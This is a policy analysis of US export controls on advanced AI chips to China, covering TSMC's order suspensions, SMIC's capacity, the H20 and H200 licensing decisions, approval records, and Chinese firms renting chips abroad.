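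The November change may have affected the car chips less than it seems. The NX9031 and the Journey 6P both have more than 30 billion transistors, which put them over the limit for 2025 and 2026. By the companies' own figures, TSMC should have needed a licence for them since 31 January 2025. BIS does not publish individual licences, so outsiders cannot tell whether these chips had licences, came from earlier stock or reached their designers in some other way. The Journey 6P would have qualified in 2029, when the limit for chips without HBM was due to rise to 40 billion, but BIS has now removed that option.

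The 2025 rule was less of an obstacle for Horizon's older or smaller chips. The Journey 5, for example, is a 16-nanometre chip with an advertised speed of 128 trillion operations a second, and TSMC could vouch for it without a licence. Horizon sells to many carmakers, so a delay there could affect more car models than one at Nio. But those carmakers can switch to Nvidia for later models, while Horizon needs BIS's agreement to become an approved designer.

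The NX9031 and the Turing could also be above the general TPP limit of 4,800, depending on how the companies measured their speed. Nio has said that one NX9031 matches four of the leading chips on the market, which at the time meant Orin. Four Orins have a combined TPP of 4,064, so the NX9031 would be under the limit if Nio measured both chips the same way. Xpeng puts three Turing chips in some cars and in its IRON robot. If its figure of about 750 TOPS per chip excludes sparsity, each has a TPP of about 6,000. Such a chip would be controlled even without the foundry rule, although the exemption from the stricter data centre tiers would make it easier to sell.

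The foundry rule affects robot makers less if they buy their processors instead of designing them. Unitree, for example, uses Nvidia's Jetson modules in several of its robots. Nvidia is an approved designer and its modules are under the limit, so the rule makes little difference to companies like Unitree until they try to replace Nvidia's modules with their own chips.

### TSMC suspends orders

Reuters' sources said TSMC had ordered a halt to affected work on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer got a US licence. TSMC told Reuters only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable.

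The Straits Times also reports that the company's guidance limits affected designers mostly to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. The company tells staff to check customers' parent companies, large shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, Europe, Japan or the United States.

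A 28-nanometre process is not a good substitute for newer ones in many advanced device chips. It fits roughly 15 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the O1's 19 billion transistors would need almost 1,300 square millimetres, which is 12 times the chip's present area and more than a lithography machine can print in one piece. Horizon's Journey 2, launched in 2019 and made on a 28-nanometre process, performed 4 trillion operations a second, one 140th of the Journey 6P's advertised speed. That is enough to recognise lane markings and other cars but not to run a large driving model. Older processes are still useful for simpler parts, such as power controllers and basic sensors.

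Samsung also paused some shipments. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, relays a Financial Times report that names Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin and ByteDance as Samsung's Chinese customers. The pause did not affect all of their chips, and its size is unconfirmed. Sputnik's Chinese service, a Russian state outlet relaying the same report, adds that TSMC makes processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo phones. TSMC may not have paused all of those processors, because the three companies also use chips from approved designers.

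There is less evidence about cars. Morales lists car and television chips among those the rule threatens, and Faisal also mentions cars. But the Reuters article names no Chinese customer, and neither 박 nor Sputnik names a carmaker or Horizon. The published rule covers Chinese-designed car chips at 16 nanometres and below, but it doesn't show how many orders TSMC has stopped.

An industry source quoted by 박 expected the US government to license chips for consumer phones but warned that waiting for licences could seriously disrupt production. The warning seems plausible, because phone makers plan launches around fixed dates and cannot easily change the processor a few months before. When BIS introduced the presumption in 2025, it expected only 375 more licence applications a year across all companies. It may now receive applications for many ordinary chips that never needed a licence before.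 If BIS approves them within weeks, the rule will mostly mean paperwork and some delay for Chinese phone makers. If it takes many months or treats them like applications for real AI chips, designing an advanced chip in China will become a much riskier investment.

The suspensions may matter more for data centres than for devices. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, though Reuters could not verify how those arrangements worked. Losing that access would leave these designers competing for manufacturing capacity at SMIC, which already makes Huawei's phone and AI chips.

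### Phones and AI chips share SMIC's factories

SMIC is the obvious alternative to TSMC for a Chinese chip designer. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) reports on an analysis of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. The analysis found that SMIC had made the phone's Kirin 9030 processor on N+3, the third generation of its 7-nanometre-class technology. Some of the chip's metal wires were closer together than those made with Intel's newest process, but the analysis also showed that China's chipmaking still has limits.

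SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, so an O1 made on it would need at least 168 square millimetres instead of 109, and an NX9031 would need about 440. At the defect rate Epoch AI used in its example, about 65% of the O1 dies and 32% of the NX9031 dies would work. SMIC could therefore make such chips, though they would cost more and probably use more power. The designers would first have to adapt their chips to SMIC's process, and carmakers would have to test them again for safety.

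The larger problem is limited factory capacity. At the same defect rate, one wafer can yield either roughly 320 working phone chips of 137 square millimetres or enough dies for about 25 Ascend 950s. If Huawei needed 50 million of these phone chips a year, making them would take about 13,000 wafers a month, more than a fifth of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. Those wafers could instead supply dies for nearly 4 million Ascend 950s a year.

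China could not currently get 4 million more AI chips by giving up phone chips, because Huawei does not have enough HBM for anywhere near that number. Many of the extra dies would have to wait for memory. Phone chips use ordinary low-power memory, so they can fill factory capacity that AI chips cannot yet use. As Chinese companies make more HBM, SMIC will have to choose between phone chips and AI chips more often.

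Device makers were already short of parts before the November rule. Memory prices were at a record and capacity was limited at SMIC and other Chinese suppliers, according to Now Finance, a Hong Kong news service relaying the Financial Times. If TSMC's suspensions last, Xiaomi and Horizon may also try to buy capacity at SMIC, where they would at first compete with Huawei and Cambricon for wafers that those two already depend on. No public figures show how SMIC divides its advanced capacity among customers, so it is hard to say who would lose out, but Huawei's size and close ties to SMIC give it an advantage over newcomers.

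### Small models come from large ones

Restrictions on data centre chips can also affect the models that devices run. Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it on the output of a larger one. DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with the help of R1. At 4 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter version takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a good phone.

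Carmakers do something similar. In April 2025 Xpeng said it was developing a 72-billion-parameter driving model in the cloud and would use it to train smaller models for its cars. The large model would be too slow to run in a car. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 36 gigabytes, and a chip with Thor's memory bandwidth would need about 0.13 seconds to read it once. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 3.7 metres in that time, and the chip may have to read the parameters several times for each driving decision.

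Distillation itself needs little computing power. If each of the 800,000 examples is 5,000 tokens long, training a 7-billion-parameter model on all of them once takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. Running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, one H100 would finish in about five days, and eight H20s in about four. Nearly any company that can buy or rent a server can do this, so the limits on arithmetic speed are not a serious obstacle to making a small model once a good large one exists.

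Training the large model and having it write the examples is the expensive part. If a shortage of chips holds back the best Chinese models, the small models derived from them should eventually fall behind too. A phone maker can get around this by starting from an open model that another company has already trained, including an American one, and adapting it to its phones. A carmaker depends more on its own data centre, because driving models are trained on video and sensor data that isn't in a public language model's training data.

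This makes Xpeng and Nio more vulnerable to chip shortages than a phone maker that needs a small AI assistant, even if all three can buy or make the processors for their products. But the size of the effect is unknown. Comparing small Chinese and American models would not reveal its size, because the models' quality also depends on data, training methods and how much each company spends.

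## April 2025 to November 2026: when sales depend on a licence

Nvidia designed the A800, the H800 and the H20 to fit under published limits, so it could sell them in China without permission. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 anyway. Since then, legal sales of Nvidia's main data centre chips to China have depended on officials' decisions, first in Washington and soon afterwards in Beijing as well. BIS later approved hundreds of thousands of much faster chips for Chinese buyers, but most had not reached the mainland by November 2026.

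### The H20 requirement and its reversal

The licence requirement came in a notice to Nvidia on 9 April 2025, not in a published rule. Nvidia told investors that it covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials said they were worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Supporters of tighter controls had wanted a limit on memory bandwidth, and the notice in effect set one at the H20's level. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also had to get licences for its MI308.

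Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter for H20 inventory and for supplies it had committed to buy. It also expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter. At $12,300 a chip, those sales would have supplied Chinese companies with roughly 650,000 H20s in three months.

In July 2025, after intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, the US government assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments and cleared AMD to sell the MI308 again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia still needed licences, although Becher writes that chips like the H20 could now flow freely.

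In August the government also set a charge of 15% of the revenue from these sales. Its legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

The fee could not bring in the billions of dollars Becher thought possible, because Beijing had begun to discourage purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden ways to track it or switch it off, which Nvidia denied. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and a 15% share of that would be about $7.5 million. Those sales were around 1% of what Nvidia had sold in the quarter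 when the requirement began.

### The H200 decision

In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. In return, Nvidia agreed to give the government 25% of those sales, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed of the H20, the chip the government had blocked in April, and 20% more memory bandwidth. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, it processes prompts as fast as an H100 and generates each token in 14.6 milliseconds, faster than either the H20 or the H100. A company that buys H200s can train large models and serve them on the same hardware.

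The House Select Committee on China (2025) objected in a letter to the commerce secretary four days after the announcement, arguing that progress in AI depends on total computing power, not on the efficiency of each chip. This is a good reply to the point that the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained banned, because a company can make up for older chips by buying more of them.

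Other lawmakers in the House worried that BIS would not apply the planned reviews strictly, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). On 21 January, less than a week after the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Chinese buyers therefore had to consider from the start that Congress might cut off sales again.

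### The conditions of the January 2026 rule

On 15 January 2026, the rule in the Federal Register moved licence applications for some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
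| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and it seems to have set the TPP limit to fit the MI325X, whose TPP is less than 1% below the limit. The bandwidth limit also counts memory outside the chip's package, so a designer cannot get under it by moving memory elsewhere on the board. There is no limit on link speed, memory capacity or power use, but the seller has to report all three.

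For each product, a seller's exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The cap is defined by shipments in the preamble and by total processing performance (TPP) in the legal text, but for a single product the two give the same result. The count runs from the chip's launch to the date of the licence application. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to US customers by then, it could send up to one million to China.

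For three years Nvidia had responded to each set of limits with a new product, but the cap in the January rule also makes it pointless to design another chip like the H20. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its cap, which is half of those sales, would be zero. BIS adds in its summary that the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published, so the rule rewards Nvidia for selling older chips.

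**Supply.** The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, and that making the chips for China will not take up foundry capacity that could serve American customers. These requirements address the complaint that H20s had taken up capacity needed for American buyers. The H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are both made with TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, so Nvidia would find it easier to certify the capacity requirement for chips already in stock than for new production.

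**Testing.** Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must confirm that the chips are no faster than the seller has declared. The laboratory may test just a sample, but must do so in the country. BIS probably learns little from these tests, because the H200 is a standard product. But they force Nvidia to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States first, where they incur a 25% import tariff, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The government thus gets its share by taxing an import, which the Constitution allows, rather than an export.

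**The customer.** The chips may not go to military users or weapons programmes, and companies on the Entity List may not buy them or use them remotely. That excludes Z.ai, which BIS put on the list in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers, and the seller passes this on to BIS. BIS can verify the certifications with "any methods it deems appropriate", but American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China.

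If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the seller must give BIS a list of the intended users who are in any of eight countries, including China, or whose parent companies are based in one of them. For Alibaba's cloud business, that could mean naming every Chinese customer who might use an H200. Keeping the chips for Alibaba's own models is simpler, but it leaves fewer for start-ups that depend on renting.

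Cloud providers must also promise that neither they nor their customers will pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, this condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s without BIS's agreement. The rule does not mention open publication, so BIS might interpret the condition more narrowly.

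### The same chip in Shanghai and in Malaysia

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Suppose ByteDance wants 10,000 H200s. BIS's policy depends on where they come from and where they go:

| Route | Review policy |
|---|---|
| From the United States to ByteDance in Shanghai | Case by case |
| Straight from Taiwan to ByteDance in Shanghai | Presumption of denial |
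| From a dealer in Singapore to ByteDance in Shanghai | Presumption of denial |
| From the United States to ByteDance's own data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |

The second and third rows are consistent with the testing requirement and the tariff, since chips on those routes would avoid both. The last row is harder to justify on security grounds, because American officials can inspect a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in Shanghai, and the Chinese government has less control over it. BIS does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the 50% cap counts only exports to China and Macau, so chips for Chinese-owned data centres elsewhere would not count towards it.

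A Chinese company could still rent computing power abroad from a non-Chinese owner, a practice BIS did not address until November 2026. But to own licensed H200s, it had to install them in China, which also required Beijing's permission.

### How many chips BIS approved

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that sellers asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026.

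EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists these buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | – |

These add up to 572,000, so licences for other purchases cover the remaining 308,000, roughly. None of the seven is a model start-up like DeepSeek or Moonshot. BYD's allocation is much smaller than the others, but it is almost twice as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and each chip is at least as fast as those. That would be a big help to a carmaker developing its own driving model.

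The figure of 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that BIS capped each licence at that number, although the rule sets no such limit. ByteDance and Tencent were each approved for 75,000 chips from each supplier, with the AMD chips going to subsidiaries.

To export 300,000 chips under the 50% cap, AMD would need to have shipped at least 600,000 of the same models to American customers. Outsiders cannot check whether it has, because AMD does not publish unit sales.

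If every approved chip had arrived, Chinese companies would have gained at least as much arithmetic speed as Epoch AI expected from Huawei's entire 2026 output. With 75,000 H200s, a company could repeat V3's pre-training in about a day and a half if it used them as efficiently as DeepSeek used its H800s.

### How many chips arrived

The tables in the records, dated 11 May 2026, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" H200s and similar chips had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong. He called the quantity trivial, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted as shipped in China in the first half of 2026 must therefore be almost entirely other models,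 or chips that arrived without a licence.

Chinese companies still wanted H200s, but their government was the main obstacle to sales. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let H200s into the country, and that officials had warned technology companies to buy them only when necessary. The government wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and each H200 they buy is a lost sale for Huawei or Cambricon.

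By August Beijing had relented a little, introducing its own case-by-case import licences, and ByteDance and Tencent had received their first H200s. However, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. It puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips, compared with 75,000 in the records.

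Beijing wanted most of the chips to stay outside the mainland, while Washington's default was to deny them to Chinese-owned data centres outside China. Only Hong Kong satisfied both policies, because US export law treats it as part of China but it has its own customs border with the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that Hong Kong cannot power the chips it was supposed to hold. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

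That many had piled up there by early November, according to two people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. That is enough to repeat V3's pre-training in about 11 days, but less than a seventh of what BIS had approved for each of the biggest buyers.

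The newest sales figures come from Nvidia's earnings call on 17 November. Colette Kress, the company's new interim chief executive, said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter, whereas the H20 had brought in a tenth of its revenue in early 2025. Kress added that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, and AsiaOne notes that she did not say whether the halt was permanent.

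These numbers are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia charged between $20,000 and $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 60,000 to 120,000 H200s. That could plausibly cover the companies that received about 10,000 each, some smaller buyers and part of the stock in Hong Kong. It cannot cover the whole stock, because 600,000 chips would then be $4,000 each. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

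According to the licensing records, at least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's, so Nvidia had approval for at most about 580,000 by May. The Hong Kong stock and the mainland deliveries add up to more than that. BIS may have approved more H200s after May, but no public record shows it. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of the Hong Kong stock also arrived within the following four months.

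The most reliable conclusion is that tens of thousands of licensed H200s, perhaps somewhat over 100,000, reached users on the mainland. It is not known what share of the approved AMD chips arrived.

### Pressure on the licensing staff

Other departments, including Defense, State and Energy, review licence applications alongside BIS and can object to them. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in the preceding months to approve H200 sales faster. According to Stanciuc, two of the three said that Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

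All the sources are anonymous, and wanting faster decisions is not improper in itself. Overriding objections is more serious, because case-by-case review has little value if the result is decided beforehand. But "recent months" is vague, and most of the pressure may have come after May, in which case it would not explain the approvals in the committee's records.

Those records brought criticism from both parties. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, objected that BIS had approved chips for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD among them. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licences with little scrutiny.

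BIS may not have broken its own rule by approving these buyers' licences. The January rule excludes companies on the Entity List and military users as BIS defines them, but it does not refer to the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The criticism therefore applies more to the conditions BIS chose than to how it handled these buyers.

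Mast also complained about the licence applications, because Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of the chips being diverted as low in every one. Some of Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called fake and suspected of smuggling. The New York Times had found their offices empty. Neither firm answered CNBC's questions, and Mast did not make clear whether BIS had approved any sales through them. But if the suspicion is right, the low ratings show how much the system relies on what sellers tell BIS.

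The administration and the companies defended the process. BIS told CNBC that several agencies take part in its decisions and that Congress had also received information about denials. Nvidia said that the reviews had taken more than half a year, and that the conditions were strict and the volumes limited. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thought that approving about one chip in four did not look like approving everything.

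That ratio is weaker evidence of careful review than it seems. At $20,000 each, 3.4 million chips would cost $68 billion, and an applicant who expects cuts has good reason to ask for more than it needs. If BIS gave most large buyers 75,000 chips whatever they requested, the approval rate could be low even without careful review.

### What uncertainty does to a buyer's plans

A Chinese company that wanted to base a data centre on Nvidia chips would have had to adjust its plans repeatedly in 20 months:

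| Date | What changed for the buyer |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence, and deliveries stop |
| July 2025 | Washington allows the H20 again |
| August 2025 | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the much faster H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS publishes its conditions, and Chinese customs blocks the chip |
| By May 2026 | BIS has approved 879,868 chips |
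| August 2026 | The first H200s arrive under Chinese import licences |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them |

Delay alone makes a chip less valuable to its buyer. The first H200s arrived eight months after Trump's announcement. If a chip is worth running for four years from the day a company could have bought it, an eight-month wait takes away a sixth of that time. Nvidia's newer chips also keep improving during the wait.

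A buyer has to choose its chips before it prepares the building, because Nvidia's and Huawei's systems need different racks, cooling and power supplies. Engineers also have to adapt their software to one or the other. A company that prepares for H200s and does not get them is left with an empty hall, but one that switches to Huawei early may regret it if Nvidia's chips arrive.

The choice also depends on what the chips are for. Suppose a company has room for a fixed number of chips and must order either H200s or Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. The Ascend has 83% of the H200's memory bandwidth but only 51% of its TPP. If the Ascends are certain to arrive, a company that mainly generates text should expect more performance from them once the H200's chance of arriving falls below 83%. A company that needs arithmetic speed for training should still choose the H200 until that chance falls to about half.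 Huawei also has long waiting lists, and its chips take more effort to program, so both thresholds should be lower. But an unreliable supply of Nvidia chips still pushes companies towards Huawei for inference well before training, and Chinese companies have moved in that order.

Prices also reflect the scarcity. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) found a university purchase from October in which two H200 cards were priced at 437,350 yuan each, about $65,000. By late October, the quoted price of a server with eight H200s in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, while hundreds of thousands of H200s reportedly sat in Hong Kong. The quote does not prove that anyone paid that price.

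Nvidia could not plan much better than its customers. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late August the company forecast no data centre revenue from China, even though it had just shipped its first H200s there. It then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s there that quarter and again left China out of its next forecast. A supplier that expects no sales has little reason to reserve foundry capacity for them, especially after writing off $4.5 billion on the H20, so chips may not arrive for many months after a sudden change of policy.

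BIS can suspend or revoke a licence after approving it, as it did in 2024 with licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell certain chips to Huawei. Chinese companies therefore have a reason to take delivery of as many chips as they can while sales are allowed, as they did with the A800 in 2023. ByteDance and Tencent can afford to do that and buy Huawei's chips as well. A start-up usually cannot afford both, so it has more to gain from renting chips that someone else has already installed.

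## 2023 to November 2026: renting chips abroad, and smuggling

Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in foreign data centres or buy ones smuggled into China in violation of US law. Renting was generally legal until November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for it. The Institute for Progress estimates that renting and smuggling each supplied more than a fifth of China's AI computing power in 2026.

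### Why renting was legal

The export controls governed where a chip went and who received it. When ByteDance rents an H100 in Malaysia, it sends data and instructions over the network and gets results back. The chip stays in its owner's rack, so nobody exports, reexports or transfers it to a Chinese company. The Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) points out that such rentals were legal even inside the United States.

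Before November 2026, the need for a licence therefore depended on the chip's owner and location:

| Owner of the H100s ByteDance uses | Location | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Shanghai | Yes |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| A non-Chinese cloud company | Malaysia | No |
| ByteDance's American subsidiary | United States | No |
| An American cloud company | United States | No |

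The fourth row follows from the definition of an export, which excludes sales within the United States even if the buyer's parent company is foreign. ByteDance could therefore own H100s in Virginia but not in Malaysia. Tan thinks Chinese companies still preferred to rent in other countries because US agencies have more power to collect intelligence inside the United States. However, little public information is available about rentals there.

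Military and intelligence uses were an exception. In May 2025 BIS warned that a cloud provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, so they may not know.

BIS could also have put conditions on chip export licences to restrict whom a foreign data centre served, but according to Tan it had not done so in the past. Such conditions usually wouldn't have applied in Malaysia, where a non-Chinese company could import H100s without a licence.

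### Earlier attempts to restrict renting

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have shown the government who was renting chips, but it would not have stopped anyone from renting them, and it would not have covered an independent Malaysian provider. The department never finalised the proposal, although Chip Briefing's *Weekly* newsletter notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed customer checks of this kind.

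The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited the supply of chips to rent. It set no cap for close allies but limited most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP per chip. Data centre operators with special approval could have exceeded the cap. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*, Chinese companies could then keep leasing chips abroad as long as a compliant third party owned and managed them.

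Congress instead tried to add remote access to the definition of an export, through the Remote Access Security Act. The act would let BIS require licences for cloud services and punish providers that ignored the requirement, but would not itself ban any rental. A 2024 version passed the House and stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, but it was still not law when BIS issued its own rule ten months later.

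Supporters of the bill argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use over a network. Tan suggests that the government might have left this gap open because American companies earned money from it, Washington could threaten to close it in a negotiation, and US intelligence agencies might learn what Chinese developers were doing. The intelligence argument is stronger for American cloud providers, which US surveillance law covers, than for a Malaysian company with its own servers. The bargaining argument is also limited, because a government can cut off access only once and China can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

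### Owner, operator, tenant and lender

The largest concentration of such data centres is in Southeast Asia, particularly in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026.

A rental usually involves four parties:

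| Party | What it contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre operator | Building, power and cooling | DayOne or Bridge in Johor |
| Chip owner | Servers and the staff who run them | A non-Chinese cloud company |
| Tenant | Rent, often under a contract of five to seven years | ByteDance |
| Lender | Money for the building or the servers | Banks in Southeast Asia, Europe and China |

The operator can also own the chips, but a Chinese tenant could not. ByteDance could rent a whole building in Johor and plan its layout, but if it ordered H100s for the building, the seller would need a licence.

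In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, finds that companies built only 16% of Southeast Asia's data centres for their own use, compared with 48% of capacity in the United States. Other owners rent out the rest. Bridge and DayOne hold 35% of the capacity of the ten largest operators, and their ties to China are mainly through ByteDance.

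Data centres in Southeast Asia have raised $48 billion since 2023 in syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. Southeast Asian banks supplied 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Chinese banks have pledged more to the data centres' tenants. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion to ByteDance, 64% of the loan it reportedly wanted for data centres in the region. American investors have put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese connections that build, supply or run data centres there, according to a New York Times finding cited in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026).

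A tenant's nationality mattered little under the export rules, as a contract in Norway shows. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, rented the chips from the British company Nscale and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Spring would have counted as Chinese if it had bought the B200s, because of its ultimate parent, but as a tenant it received no chips, so the parent made no difference. Nscale has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). One of them lets Tencent use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia.

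Tencent also agreed to pay $1.2 billion to rent 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider. That is $80,000 per chip, or about $1.80 an hour if the contract lasts five years. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, which has less than half the B200's arithmetic speed. Chinese companies may therefore have paid little or no premium to rent abroad, though this estimate depends on the contract's length.

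### Training abroad and bringing the model home

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. TechSpot dates a steady shift abroad to April 2025, when the US government began to require licences for the H20. The requirement may have moved these companies' computing work out of China as well as reducing it.

Smaller companies also rented chips. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train models for finance and science. Moonshot expects that without foreign computing power, the time between its major releases would grow from six months to more than a year, according to *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). Its Kimi K3 model had already drawn attention to Chinese firms renting chips abroad. In August 2026 a US agency was mapping how they did this, according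 to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Training suits a distant data centre because the developer only has to move data. The 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V3 would take up about 59 terabytes at four bytes each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in about 13 hours. The finished model takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and could come back in nine minutes. Images and video are much bulkier, and some companies carried their data by hand. Asia Times relays a Wall Street Journal report that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers. With eight chips per server, that would be 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3.

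Once the model was back in China, the company could run it on H20s or Huawei's Ascend chips, so it needed rented chips mainly for training. Serving Chinese users from Malaysia was less attractive, partly because Chinese law restricts the transfer of personal data abroad. But the company could use the same data centre to serve customers outside China.

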